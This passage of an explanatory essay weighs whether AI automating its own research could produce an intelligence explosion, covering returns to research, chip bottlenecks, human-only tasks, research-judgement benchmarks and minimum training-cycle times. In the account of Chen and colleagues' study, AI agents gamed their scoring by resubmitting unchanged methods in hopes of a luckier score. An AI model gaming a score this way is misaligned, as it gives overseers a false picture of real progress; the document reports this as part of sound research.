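Even an exact value of r would not determine the date, because r is the ratio of λ to β, while how fast doubling times shrink depends on the difference between them. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 6 months again, the total time is about 55 months if λ is 1, about 90 months if λ is 0.6, and about 176 months if λ is 0.3.

These cases are very hard to distinguish using historical data, because research effort and technology have grown together so steadily. In Bloom's figures for the US economy, the correlation between the two is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations for separating λ from β.

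The simple model also assumes that research requires only thinking. AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and with a fixed stock of chips, that supply doesn't grow with A in the same way. Ho and Whitfill estimate that if extra labour can partly make up for missing experiments, the effective r falls to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion can happen only if labour can readily replace computing power in research. However, better software could reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and Eth and Davidson expect abundant AI labour to design experiments better and learn more from small ones.

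Research effort is also hard to measure. Language models use "residual connections", a design that draws heavily on computer vision research, which a count of language papers would miss. Similarly, a count of OpenAI's staff excludes the university research that the company relies on. Ho and Whitfill think the true r may be higher than such counts imply, because university research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have. If effort grew more slowly while A grew at the same rate, r is higher.

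The self-improvement loop depends on how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run, but some estimates measure other kinds of improvement. The computer vision figures measure the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience a system needs to learn. Epoch AI therefore cautions that r = 1 is not always the relevant threshold for these estimates.

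The model has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough AI researchers it would allow any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Jones built the model for economies in which productivity and the number of researchers grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion could multiply research labour many times within a few years, and economists haven't tested the model on growth anywhere near that fast.

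Finally, AI researchers in the model become more numerous but not smarter. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as roughly a lower bound, since AI companies could also use the labour to build more intelligent systems. Ho and Whitfill are less sure how including intelligence would change r. Greater intelligence might help research far more than greater numbers, which would raise r. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case using it as the measure of progress would lower r.

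### The argument over diminishing returns

The dispute predates the estimates. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* compares the returns from using intelligence to build more intelligence with k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a uranium pile leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first artificial self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006. The neutron level took two minutes to double because growth depended on the small share of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

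Yudkowsky uses the pile as an illustration, without claiming that AI would behave like uranium. The example shows that a return barely above 1 can produce a slow rise or a very fast one, depending on how long each cycle takes.

His evidence for high returns comes partly from human evolution. If intelligence became steeply harder to improve, evolution should have needed far longer for each new advance. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could use its gains to increase its own size and speed, so he expects its growth curve to be much steeper than humanity's.

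The evolutionary evidence counts against the idea that returns collapse somewhere below the human level. It is much less useful for estimating r, because there is no agreed measure of how far intelligence rose at each step and natural selection works differently from a research team. Yudkowsky also devotes a section of his paper to a selection effect, which is that only a species that became intelligent could look back and ask how hard it was. He calls his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

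In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the rate at which a system improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. If intelligence doubles every 18 months while effort stays constant, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, attributes this inference to Bostrom, who bases it on the record of Moore's law and of progress in software.

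If AI then takes over the research and its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, the rate of improvement grows as the square of intelligence. If AI starts out contributing as much effort as the people it replaces, the 18-month doublings give way to growth that mathematically reaches infinity in about 26 months. In Jones's terms, this assumes that λ is 1 and β is 0, meaning that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find.

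Thorstad denies that intelligence has been doubling every 18 months. Hardware has improved at roughly that pace, but he argues that each improvement has added less intelligence than the last, so resistance has been rising. Bloom and his co-authors further object that effort hasn't been constant. In their figures, American research effort grew nearly thirtyfold between 1948 and 2014, while productivity grew about two and a half times. They concluded that ideas are getting harder to find.

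Defenders of the runaway claim can accept that conclusion. Ideas get harder to find in every example with β above 0, including both of the singular cases above, and an explosion only requires AI labour to grow faster than the difficulty. For computer hardware, Davidson estimated that the price of computing power has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, though he may have overestimated this. That gives an r of about 7, far above the threshold, even though each halving of the price has needed more research than the last.

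Bloom's evidence has weaknesses. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the US figures, they could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. If we assume it did have an effect, which is reasonable on other grounds, we can still conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, but the data provide little independent support for that assumption. Other critics have argued that the results depend on how one measures effort.

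Growth could accelerate even if r is low for the whole economy. The threshold of 1 applies when the stock of chips is fixed. If better AI also pays for more chips, research labour grows faster than A, so a lower r is enough. Epoch AI thinks better software and more chips together are more likely to produce accelerating growth than better software alone.

Diminishing returns are one of Thorstad's five grounds for doubt, but he grants that a strong enough growth assumption would overcome them. He objects that the people making such assumptions have not given good reasons for them. The software estimates are an attempt to supply those reasons. So far they don't settle the dispute, because they are far higher than the estimates for the whole economy but their ranges extend well below 1.

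The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things, as the example of chess shows. Princeton CITP suggested that designing machines might have the same diminishing returns that the steady rise in chess ratings seems to show. If the rate of progress were proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence at time T would grow roughly as T × log T, barely faster than a straight line. But Erdil and colleagues count about 99 rating points as equivalent to a doubling of computing power. On their scale, steady gains in rating are exponential gains in efficiency, and chess falls only a little short of the threshold. Efficiency is the right scale for estimating how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips can run, but it doesn't measure how much better each of them is at research.

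## Limits set by human work and by experiments

The work that AI can't do limits how much extra AI researchers can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 20 working days, with 18 days of work that AI can do and 2 days of decisions that only people can make. AI that works ten times faster cuts the project to 3.8 days. AI that works a hundred times faster cuts it to 2.18 days, and no AI can get it below 2. The first tenfold gain in AI speed makes the project about five times faster, and the second makes it less than twice as fast again.

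Once human decisions cap the research output of a self-improvement loop, progress starts to slow rather than continuing at a steady rate, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

A real laboratory has more freedom than this example allows. If AI labour becomes abundant while another input stays scarce, managers can reorganise the work to use more AI labour and less of the scarce input. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do this. Economists define it by how a company responds to prices. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, the company uses about σ% more chips per researcher.

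Most models in this debate use a formula in which σ stays the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes. For labour L and computing power K with equal weights, research output is:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose labour and chips both start at 1 and only labour grows. If σ is 0.5, ten times as much labour raises output 1.8-fold and a hundred times as much raises it 1.98-fold, but output never reaches double its starting level. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, so the same increases in labour raise output 3.2-fold and 10-fold, and output has no ceiling. If σ is 2, they raise it 4.3-fold and 30-fold. If σ is 0, the laboratory needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs a car for every driver, and extra labour alone does not raise output.

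In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour would grow while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stayed about the same. Either could hold back the explosion.

### Tasks that only people can do

The standard growth model counts all research labour in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Taken literally, this means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and instead divides AI research into tasks. In this model, AI can do a share α of the tasks, and the rest need people. The number of human researchers and the computing power that runs the AI researchers both stay fixed.

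In this model, AI progress helps research by increasing capability and efficiency. Capability is the share α of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks, so it determines the amount of AI labour. Doing an automated task better also counts as efficiency, so an AI that writes excellent code is equivalent to one that writes adequate code with less computing power.

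However much AI labour there is, research output can't rise above a ceiling that depends on how much people still have to do. As a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone, the ceiling is:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli sets σ between tasks at 0.61, which makes the exponent about −2.56. If AI can do 50% of the tasks, unlimited AI labour allows about 6 times as much research as humans would do alone. The limit is about 370 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks, and about 130,000 times if it can do 99%.

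The ceiling at 90% is far higher than 10 because two effects multiply. People who used to spread their time over every task can concentrate on the remaining tenth, which gives each of those tasks ten times as much human work. Substitution adds a further factor of 37, because abundant AI work on the other nine tenths of the tasks partly makes up for the shortage in the last tenth. If σ were 0, this substitution would be impossible and the ceiling would be exactly 10.

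A company would need an enormous amount of AI labour to approach the higher ceilings. The table shows research output at σ = 0.61, again as a multiple of the human-only level.

| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

In the 50% column, AI labour grows from 10 to 1,000 but research output rises by only about a third, because the human tasks limit it. In the top row, output stays at 11 when automation rises from 90% to 99%. Automating more tasks doesn't add AI labour, so output can't exceed the sum of human and AI labour.

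Progress in efficiency and progress in capability therefore cannot substitute for each other. Tadepalli proves that the slower of the two determines long-run growth in his model, where each has its own return. The efficiency return is the r of the simpler models. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion happens only if both returns are above 1.

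To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. No published list shows which of those tasks AI can do, so he infers the rate from how long tasks take people. The evaluation organisation METR measures the "time horizon" of AI models, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He uses 96 tasks that METR had people complete to estimate how working hours divide between short and long tasks. On that estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, and he counts only the software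 share.

The resulting capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return, his estimate of r, is 1.07. At these central values, doubling cumulative research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold but AI labour only 2.1-fold. If the efficiency return were about 6% lower, there would be no explosion.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability return was in 37%, only the efficiency return was in 7%, and neither was in the remaining 7%. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to estimate that probability.

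In 80% of the draws, the efficiency return was the lower of the two. If that is right, the supply of AI labour is more likely than the tasks that need people to stop an explosion. But this result depends heavily on two inputs that nobody knows well.

The estimate depends partly on how work is divided between short and long tasks. It uses only the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Research projects that last for weeks are far outside this range. When Tadepalli includes tasks as short as one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%.

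No one has estimated the other, σ, for research tasks, and the value of 0.61 comes from a model of automation across the whole economy. The capability return falls to about 1.4 with the slower rate of automation, and to about 1.35 with σ at 0. Either change alone leaves it above 1, but both together reduce it to about 0.54, and the human tasks then prevent an explosion.

The model also assumes that people always do some share of the work, so it can't describe fully automated research. It leaves out the chips that experiments need. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely efficient at that task, which rules out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

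### Tests of research judgement

Task length may also be a poor guide to what AI will find hard. Choosing between two research projects might take an expert an hour, but METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring, include little work of this kind. Researchers call the ability to make these choices well "research taste". Several groups tested it in 2026, and AI did much better when it could see from a score which ideas had worked.

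In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, teams of five AI agents tried to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever a user believes). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the other agents. For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

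Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven faults that the human ideas covered, the agents found a better method, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't see results and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably helped.

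In a more direct test of whether AI needs human direction, Chen and colleagues started 30 of the experiment's runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets performed about equally well, so human guidance on where to begin made no measurable difference for problems like these.

They also tried the self-improvement loop on a small scale. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct the same ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

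But the agents depended on people to choose the faults and check that the tests measured them. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer frmsaul, calls tasks like these "number-go-up tasks" and argues that even if AI did all of them, people would still have to decide which numbers were worth raising.

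*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge research proposals when they have no score to guide them. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to rate them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers confidently rated one well above the other. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%.

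Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. The test has only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, too large to rank the models reliably. But the results give no sign that research judgement improves automatically with the rapid progress models have made on other tasks.

Some of the failure may come from a correctable bias. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in same-question pairs, models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers the question.

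The human standard is also less reliable than the 77% figure suggests. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and before low-confidence ratings were filtered out. If experts' first impressions of a proposal are this inconsistent, the gap in scores may overstate how much a laboratory would lose by relying on AI judgement.

Other tests found a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions of research but did far worse on concrete approaches. But this comparison measures how closely AI resembles human researchers, so an idea better than anything people published could score badly. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall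 and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

These tests suggest that choosing problems and deciding what counts as success may be among the last tasks that people hand over to AI. How much this would slow the loop depends on σ. If these choices make up 1% of research and only people can make them, the ceiling in Tadepalli's formula is 130,000 times the human-only level when σ is 0.61, but only 100 times when σ is 0. The lower σ may be more realistic here, because good work on the wrong problem is largely wasted. But the company could avoid waiting for its human experts by letting AI choose, accepting some bad projects in return for speed.

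### Computing power for experiments

AI that could do every human task would still need chips to test its ideas. With a fixed stock of chips, a thousand times as many researchers would have a thousandth of the computing power each.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to measure how well labour can replace computing power. It uses data on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Over the period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more a company responds to such a change by increasing its computing power per researcher, the higher σ is.

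Measured this way, σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Labour and computing power would then be good substitutes, and the usual condition for a software intelligence explosion, that r is above 1, would apply.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. Computing power got cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that experiments on this scale got more expensive. For example, if the price of computing power falls by a factor of ten while the largest model needs a hundred times as much of it, an experiment a tenth of that model's size costs ten times as much as before.

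On this second measure, σ is estimated at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is close to zero, extra AI labour achieves almost nothing without more large experiments.

The companies spent a growing share of their money on computing rather than staff, which supports opposite conclusions depending on what they were buying. If they were buying computing power, its price was falling, and they were replacing an expensive input with a cheaper one. If they were buying large experiments, the price was rising faster than wages, and the companies' willingness to spend a larger share on them anyway suggests that they couldn't do without them.

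Better software would not relieve a shortage of large experiments. If it makes every chip twice as productive, a company can run experiments that are effectively twice as large, but its next flagship model will also be effectively twice as large, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. With σ below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology improves. In that case, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, and Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

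Neither estimate is secure. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always a third of what they use for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Assuming a fixed ratio makes the number of large experiments constant in the data, and Whitfill and Wu say that this could make their second estimate "badly wrong". The first estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. The second stays close to zero or below it in every version.

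Ho and Whitfill propose a controlled experiment that would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. If those with a tenth of the chips made nearly as much progress as the rest, that would count against the idea that computing power tightly limits progress. This would be better evidence because it wouldn't rely on prices or on guesses about how companies divided their chips in the past.

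### When the shortage of chips would matter

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of chips probably wouldn't slow an explosion until its late stages. He is responding to researchers at Epoch AI, who pointed out that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. They thought that a value this low in AI research would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

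The table uses the formula with equal weights to show how much faster software would progress if labour grew while chips stayed fixed. It leaves out the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find.

| σ | Labour ×10 | Labour ×1,000 | Labour ×100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
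| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

As Davidson understands them, economists' estimates of σ run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the maximum speed-up between 2-fold and 100-fold. He thinks a maximum below 10-fold is implausible, because it would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make software improve even ten times as fast as it does now. They could think of better ideas, run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the code. Most of these options don't exist in a washing machine factory, so he expects manufacturing data to exaggerate the limit on the speed-up. This argument relies on intuition about what such researchers could do, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could reasonably insist on a low maximum.

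He also objects to extrapolating the formula so far. Economists typically estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to values of σ close to 1, because nobody has tested any version of the formula over such a range.

Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that companies eventually invent ways of working that suit whichever input has become abundant. In most industries this takes years. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks, though he doesn't address whether finding better ways to work would itself take many experiments.

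Another difference is that economists' figures describe what happens when a company hires more workers, whereas AIs doing research would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how fast progress would be if everyone at their company became as good as its best employee. Their median estimate was six times as fast. Smarter researchers might choose better experiments and so get more out of the same chips.

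Much of the disagreement is about whether research needs large experiments. If it doesn't, better algorithms relieve the shortage of chips, because a company whose algorithms are twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Davidson gives two reasons for doubting that large experiments are essential. First, researchers may be able to predict the behaviour of a large model from much smaller ones. Second, the number of large experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the biggest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If large experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he says it hasn't.

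The historical argument works well against a σ of zero, because output would then fall with the scarcer input. It is weaker against a value like 0.7, since the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have made up for the loss. Labour also grew far less in that period than it would in an intelligence explosion.

Other evidence suggests that small experiments may miss some of the most valuable improvements. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli uses, retrained older types of language model with and without particular innovations. They account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Such a change might look unimportant in a small test. Researchers could still detect it by testing at several sizes and seeing whether its advantage grows, but they would have to trust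 that the trend continued up to the largest models.

Davidson also argues that AI can keep improving as long as one route to improvement needs few chips. Companies might, for example, write better software around existing models or generate better training data. The formula assumes that the scarcest input limits all research, but if there are several independent routes, the least constrained one matters most. This makes a complete halt less likely, though it doesn't show that routes needing few chips can produce enough progress to replace those needing many.

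His best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, and that in this range a shortage of chips makes little difference early on. The table only partly supports this. With a thousand times as much labour, progress is 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if it is 1. Both are large accelerations, but at 0.83 the shortage removes about two thirds of the speed-up seen at 1.

Overall, he gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce an explosion despite the shortage. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year. Effective training compute counts better software as if it were more chips. He calls his analysis a rough research note and the figures very tentative.

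AI researchers' guesses suggest that the limit is significant but not severe. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, cites interviews in which researchers expected to work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. The slowdown would be 90% if research output were proportional to computing power. The paper also cites a survey of five researchers about a laboratory in which 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each human researcher. Although this would provide 900 times as much labour, the researchers expected AI progress to become only 2 to 20 times as fast, or about 5 times on average.

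*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) directly tests part of Davidson's case by measuring how much computing power AI models need for experiments compared with human experts. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the best human attempts, with an advantage equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing power (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

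Designing experiments that need less computing power is especially valuable if σ is below 1, because it raises the maximum pace of research, while adding labour only brings research closer to that maximum. If every experiment used 2.3 times less computing power, the maximum pace would rise 2.3-fold.

The advantage may be growing quickly. Sherburn estimates that it has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. However, the models' final scores have continued to double about every 14.6 months. Each attempt had a budget of only 40 hours on a single advanced chip, or the equivalent. The results are good evidence that AI can save computing power in small experiments on problems someone else has chosen. They provide much less evidence about experiments close to the size of the largest models, where Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies the shortage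 would be most severe.

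## How short an improvement cycle can become

A company can rewrite the software around an AI model in an afternoon, while a new chip factory takes years to build. AI could speed up both, but some steps can't start until others finish, and adding researchers doesn't make these steps any faster. They set a minimum length for each kind of improvement cycle.

| Improvement | Length of a cycle | What takes the time | What AI could shorten |
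|---|---|---|---|
| Software around a model | seconds to hours | testing the new version | writing and debugging |
| Post-training | hours to months | practice on tasks, round after round | preparing tasks, reducing the number of attempts |
| Pretraining | about three months | adjusting the network many times in sequence | planning the run, getting the same ability from less training |
| Chip design | a year or more | checking the design, making the first chips | designing and checking |
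| Chip factories | years | construction, installing and tuning machines | planning, and building if robots are good enough |
| New chipmaking technology | decades | research, then developing new machines and suppliers | research |

An AI system can write itself new instructions or tools in seconds, but it then has to test whether they help. If the test includes a task that takes an hour, the cycle takes at least an hour, even if all the tasks run at once.

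Post-training has a similar limit. A leading model practises on long tasks, and each round of training builds on the one before. If one attempt takes eight hours and training needs 100 rounds, the whole process takes at least 33 days, no matter how many attempts run side by side. Post-training could even get slower as models move on to longer tasks, unless they also work faster.

Pretraining is also sequential, because each adjustment to the network starts from the result of the last. More chips can share the work of a single adjustment, but beyond a certain point they spend much of their time waiting for each other's results. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress.

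Chips take longer because someone has to manufacture them. AI could speed up the design and much of the checking, but a factory still needs months to make the first batch, and a serious mistake means making another batch. Designing a new manufacturing technique can take even longer. Ord's estimate for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, is decades.

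Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three types of intelligence explosion by how many of these loops AI takes over. A software explosion comes from better software alone, an "AI-technology" explosion adds better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion also has AI and robots making more chips.

The slower loops matter because they relieve the shortage of chips, but the software loop could repeat many times before they help. If a chip factory takes three years to build and a training run takes three months, a company could complete twelve runs in a row before the factory is finished. If software improvements ran out after the first year, the company would wait two more years for that factory's chips, though chips it had ordered earlier might arrive sooner.

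### Why the fastest loops run out of gains

Short cycles alone are not enough to set off an intelligence explosion. An AI system could redesign its own tools every few seconds, but the tools are a tiny part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord expects such a loop to run out of gains quickly.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a real example of a short loop, because each round takes only as long as writing and testing a program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an automatic test that scores programs. A language model then proposes changes to programs from a database. AlphaEvolve tests each new version and returns the best working ones to the database as starting points for further changes. It keeps some variety among them so the search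 doesn't settle on one approach too early.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve uses to write code. AlphaEvolve looked for better ways to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit the chips. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), its solutions beat those of human experts and made the kernel, the small program that does the multiplication, 23% faster on average. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%.

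These figures are consistent if the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time. Making it 23% faster cuts its running time by about 19%, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. On a 90-day run, that saves less than a day. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have left a run of about 85 days, and the gains would stop much sooner because a kernel can't do arithmetic faster than the chip it runs on.

Even a 1% saving on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is worth millions, and a 23% speed-up in every part of training would shorten a 90-day run to about 73 days. But the gains in each part are limited. Once a short loop has used them up, it needs something new to work on, such as a better model or a different chip, which usually comes from a slower loop.

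### Shorter training runs instead of better models

A company that makes training twice as efficient can train a better model in the same three months, or an equally good one in half the time. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep making their successors quicker to train, but Ord notes that they didn't suggest this could continue forever.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson roughly estimates that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. If training still took three months, it would take up a growing share of each cycle, so training time has to halve as well. A company can achieve this by using a sixth doubling to shorten training instead of improving the model. The pace of progress then doubles after six efficiency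 doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Retraining slows acceleration more in a more explosive case. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings, so acceleration would take twice as long.

Training runs shrink slowly when only one in six doublings of software efficiency goes into speed. Shortening a 90-day run to a week would take about 22 doublings, or a 4.5-million-fold gain in efficiency. Shortening it to a day would take about 39, or a gain of more than 500-billion-fold.

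Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* applies the same rule in a larger simulation, and the results hardly change. The chance of fitting at least ten years of progress into one year is 19% with retraining and 17% without it. The difference may be noise, but the rule also softens slowdowns, because when progress slows, the company can use longer training runs again, which produce better models.

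A second model in Davidson's note on retraining gives much larger delays. It starts when AI takes over all the research, with software already improving about ten times faster than in early 2025. Half the computing power goes into better algorithms, and the other half continuously trains the AI. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, initial run of 30 days | Retraining, initial run of 100 days |
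|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delays are larger here because, in this model, full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. The 20% figure is based on companies shortening their runs gradually as AI speeds up research. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months of full automation unless training runs take a month or less by then, or improvements that don't require retraining turn out to be large.

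Davidson's estimates also assume that a run with half as much computation takes half as long, which is true only if the company can keep all its chips busy. If the network still needs the same number of sequential adjustments, and each takes as long as before, the run takes just as long despite using less computation. He says retraining could then slow an intelligence explosion much more.

Chan and colleagues point out that companies might avoid the wait by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training. They say it is unclear how much a model can improve this way. Each round would still build on the same pretraining, so the gains might run out for the same reason as in other short loops.

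### What a minimum cycle time does

None of these methods reduces the cycle time to zero, and Ord thinks it particularly likely that there is a minimum. Suppose the first four cycles last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If cycle times kept halving, infinitely many cycles would fit into 24 months. But if no cycle can take less than a month, the fifth and all later cycles take a month each. If each cycle doubles capability, growth from then on is exponential, with capability doubling every month.

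The first four cycles are the same in both cases, so observers can't detect the floor from them. The table shows how much capability grows with different floors, assuming each cycle doubles capability and takes half as long as the one before until cycles reach the floor.

| Shortest possible cycle | Growth after 2 years | Growth after 3 years | Yearly growth from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8-fold | 32-fold | 4-fold |
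| 3 months | 16-fold | 256-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 32-fold | 130,000-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 2 weeks | 64-fold | 4.3-billion-fold | 67-million-fold |
| no minimum | infinite | – | – |

Any floor rules out infinite growth by a finite date, but a low one still allows growth so fast that some other limit would soon have to stop it. Ord describes an explosion that meets both kinds of limit, first on cycle time and then on capability. With a one-month floor, its four phases would look like this:

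1. People do the research, and capability doubles every year. Growth is exponential.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and the cycle time falls from a year to a month. Growth is super-exponential while this lasts.
3. AI does all the research, but cycles can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, now with a doubling every month.
4. Capability approaches a limit, each cycle adds less, and the curve flattens.

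The third phase could be short. Doubling every month produces a millionfold increase in 20 months, so the phase would last less than two years if the limit were a million times the starting level.

Growth is exponential only if every cycle multiplies capability by the same factor. It becomes linear if each cycle adds the same amount, and stays super-exponential if each cycle multiplies capability by more than the last.

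The minimum cycle time could fall if AI found a different way to build AI. For example, a system that kept learning while it worked could improve without a new pretraining run. But it would still need time to try out what it had learned, so there would still be a minimum.

### Slowing the loop on purpose

Companies can also choose to lengthen their cycles. They may want time to understand a new model, test its safety or get legal advice before they start using it. Forethought's simulation assumes nobody pauses for these reasons.

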